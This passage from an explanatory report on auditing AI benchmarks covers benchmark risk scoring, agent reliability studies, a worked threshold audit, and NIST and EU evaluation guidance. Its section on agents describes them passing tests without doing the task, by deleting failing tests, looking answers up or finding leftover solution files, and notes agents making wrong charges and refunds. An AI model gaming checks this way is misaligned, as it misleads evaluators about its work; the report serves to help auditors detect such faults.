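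The scores also depend on judgment and trust. When five researchers separately scored BBQ, a test of social bias, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations, with a kappa of 0.53. McGregor and colleagues expect benchmark makers to score their own work in future because the makers know details that outsiders don't. The makers will not have to provide evidence, so a false statement about who has seen the test questions could raise a benchmark's score. Three of the 26 benchmarks, including the top-ranked AILuminate, already had a BenchRisk author among their makers. To check the longevity scores, the researchers compared them with how quickly models overtook people on seven benchmarks, but they called the sample far too small to draw conclusions.

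### Extra checks for agents

An agent can change files, use websites and run programs, so it has more ways to get a passing grade without doing the task. The international network gives examples such as deleting a failing test, looking up the answer online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. It refers evaluators of agents to the agentic benchmark checklist by Zhu and colleagues, which separates task validity from outcome validity. A task is valid if an agent can solve it only by having the ability under test, and an outcome is valid if a pass means that the agent did the task. Zhu and colleagues found that the grader for τ-bench, a customer-service test, counted empty responses as successes on some tasks. No checklist can list every shortcut in advance, but an auditor can look for faults like this one by running an agent that does nothing.

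An agent that passes without cheating may still be unreliable. If it always solves the same 70% of tasks, a company can avoid using it for the rest. If it instead has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt, it could fail on any of them, and would solve only about 17% of tasks five times in a row (0.7⁵).

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises a study by Rabanser and colleagues that measures such differences. The researchers ran 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and calculated 12 measures in four groups:

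- consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs;
- robustness to rewording, changed data formats and technical faults;
- predictability, or whether the agent's confidence matches its success; and
- safety, which covers broken rules and how much harm they do.

Agents often handled real technical faults well but failed when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, which combined the first three groups, improved only slightly. The researchers also read complete records of the agents' actions on τ-bench and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations, a pattern that the final accuracy scores did not show.

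These findings, which the researchers call preliminary, come from a few benchmarks and from models that developers have since replaced. The original grader also marked some confident, correct answers as wrong, so predictability improved for almost every agent when the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers. Five runs per task are also too few to judge an agent's reliability on any one task, since five successes out of five are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

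### A worked audit of one threshold

Suppose a company is using a safety benchmark to choose among three chatbots. A language model grades each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the benchmark counts grades 4 and 5 as unsafe. The company asks an auditor whether it should rely on that cut-off. This example is invented.

The auditor first records the makers' stated reason for the threshold of 4, which is "following earlier work". That could reflect convention or comparability, so the auditor reads the cited work. The earlier researchers used human graders and chose 4 because the graders agreed most often about whether a response reached it. This was a good reason, based on ease of measurement. To check whether it still applies, the auditor has two people grade 100 responses. They agree equally often at 3 and at 4, so the original reason no longer favours 4 over 3.

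Next, the auditor varies the cut-off. This requires no new runs, because the makers kept the grades of all 1,000 responses from each chatbot.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with grade 3 | 120 | 30 | 60 |
| Responses with grade 4 | 10 | 28 | 35 |
| Responses with grade 5 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Unsafe if the cut-off is 3 | 14% | 6% | 10% |
| Unsafe if the cut-off is 4 | 2% | 3% | 4% |
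| Unsafe if the cut-off is 5 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

A ranks as the safest chatbot at the published cut-off but the least safe at the other two. Its lead over B at the published cut-off is only 1 point, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so it could be due to chance. B beats C at every cut-off.

The auditor then compares the cut-off with a range of costs. Let a grade-3 response do 1 unit of harm, a grade-4 response x units and a grade-5 response y units. The totals for A and B are

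A: 120 + 10x + 10y

B: 30 + 28x + 2y

B does less harm whenever 18x < 90 + 8y. This is true if a grade-5 response is at least 2.25 times as bad as a grade-4 response. The company's safety staff can't agree on exact values, but all of them consider grade 5 at least ten times as bad as grade 4, because it covers instructions that could get somebody killed. They should therefore prefer B, even without settling their disagreement. The published cut-off treats grades 4 and 5 as equally bad and grade 3 as harmless, which none of them believes.

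The auditor keeps the published rates in the write-up, so that readers can compare them with older results, and adds the number of responses at each grade. The write-up should also include the original reason for the cut-off, the evidence that this reason no longer applies, and the condition under which the choice would change. Another company that thought grades 4 and 5 equally bad, and both more than nine times as bad as grade 3, would do better with A on these counts.

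The auditor has not shown that B is safe enough, or that the benchmark's prompts resemble the company's real requests. Showing either would require the methods for estimating risk, starting with a sample of what the company's users ask.

### What official guidance requires

On January 30, 2026, NIST published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary practices for voluntary use. The comment period closed on March 31. The international network's guide still cited the first draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since.

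As Princeton University describes the draft, evaluators define an objective, choose benchmarks that serve it, document their settings and qualify their claims. Four principles guide the settings: comparability, external validity, cost control and getting the best performance from the model. An evaluator could therefore justify a conventional prompt by comparability or cost. The draft treats the study of worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice for high-stakes assessments, but harm is not one of the four principles.

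The international network adopted the first three of these principles and is more specific about which choices evaluators should explain. For instance, they should document and justify their randomness settings and whether they left a model's safeguards on. They should use the same scoring rules for every model they compare, but may adapt the prompts to find out the most each model can do. Evaluators then choose settings to suit the purpose of the test instead of following an unexplained habit. But guidance can also create conventions. Evaluators may follow the suggestion to use 20% to 30% of questions for final scoring but overlook the warning that came with it, and the network's advice to use shared testing software will spread that software's default settings.

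The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets a stricter condition for developers that sign it. According to the international network, the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects what the evaluators meant to test and not a fault in the set-up. Using the same settings as everybody else helps with reproducibility but is no evidence that a result holds in real use, so a developer would need more than convention to satisfy the Code.

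A second NIST draft, NIST AI 200-2, starts from the organisation that will use the system. In NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation works through four stages to build its own assessment from its own objectives, including limiting negative effects. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents this as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. The draft comes closer than the other official documents to basing design choices on deployment. But two organisations with different assessments would find it hard to compare their results. Comments on the draft closed on October 6, 2026.

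In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on hidden datasets with common metrics and scoring, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. Organisations can submit datasets and tasks from their own fields, so the programme combines shared scoring rules with locally chosen material.

### What critics want changed

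The Princeton researchers praised the structure of the first NIST draft but objected that benchmark tests focus almost entirely on accuracy. They want evaluators to run every task several times, vary the conditions, report how severe the failures are, and state whether a person will check the system's work. In their example, an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist somebody but not to act alone. The meaning of a score would then depend on its use, as the argument from the consequences of errors requires. However, the researchers were recommending their own framework, and repeated runs multiply the cost of testing. The international network says it is still unclear which practices evaluators with small budgets should put first.

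The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations raised a more basic objection in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA had tested whether language models steer home buyers towards different neighbourhoods by race, and the letter concludes from this work that the decisions with the highest stakes are what to measure and why. If evaluators never decide to look for discrimination, careful settings and narrow margins of error won't reveal it. NFHA also learned that automatic scoring needs supervision, because people who read the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompts that the scoring program had missed. The whole test would also stop working if the company behind the judging model withdrew it.

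NFHA asked NIST for stricter standards in fields such as housing, lending, health care and criminal justice, including separate results for each legally protected group and monitoring after release. Unlike conventions, such standards would change with the stakes. NFHA also wants NIST to recommend what to do when testing shows that a system is unfit for its purpose. Evaluators would then need to know how bad a result has to be before they act on it, which the international network's guide doesn't cover because interpreting results is outside its scope.
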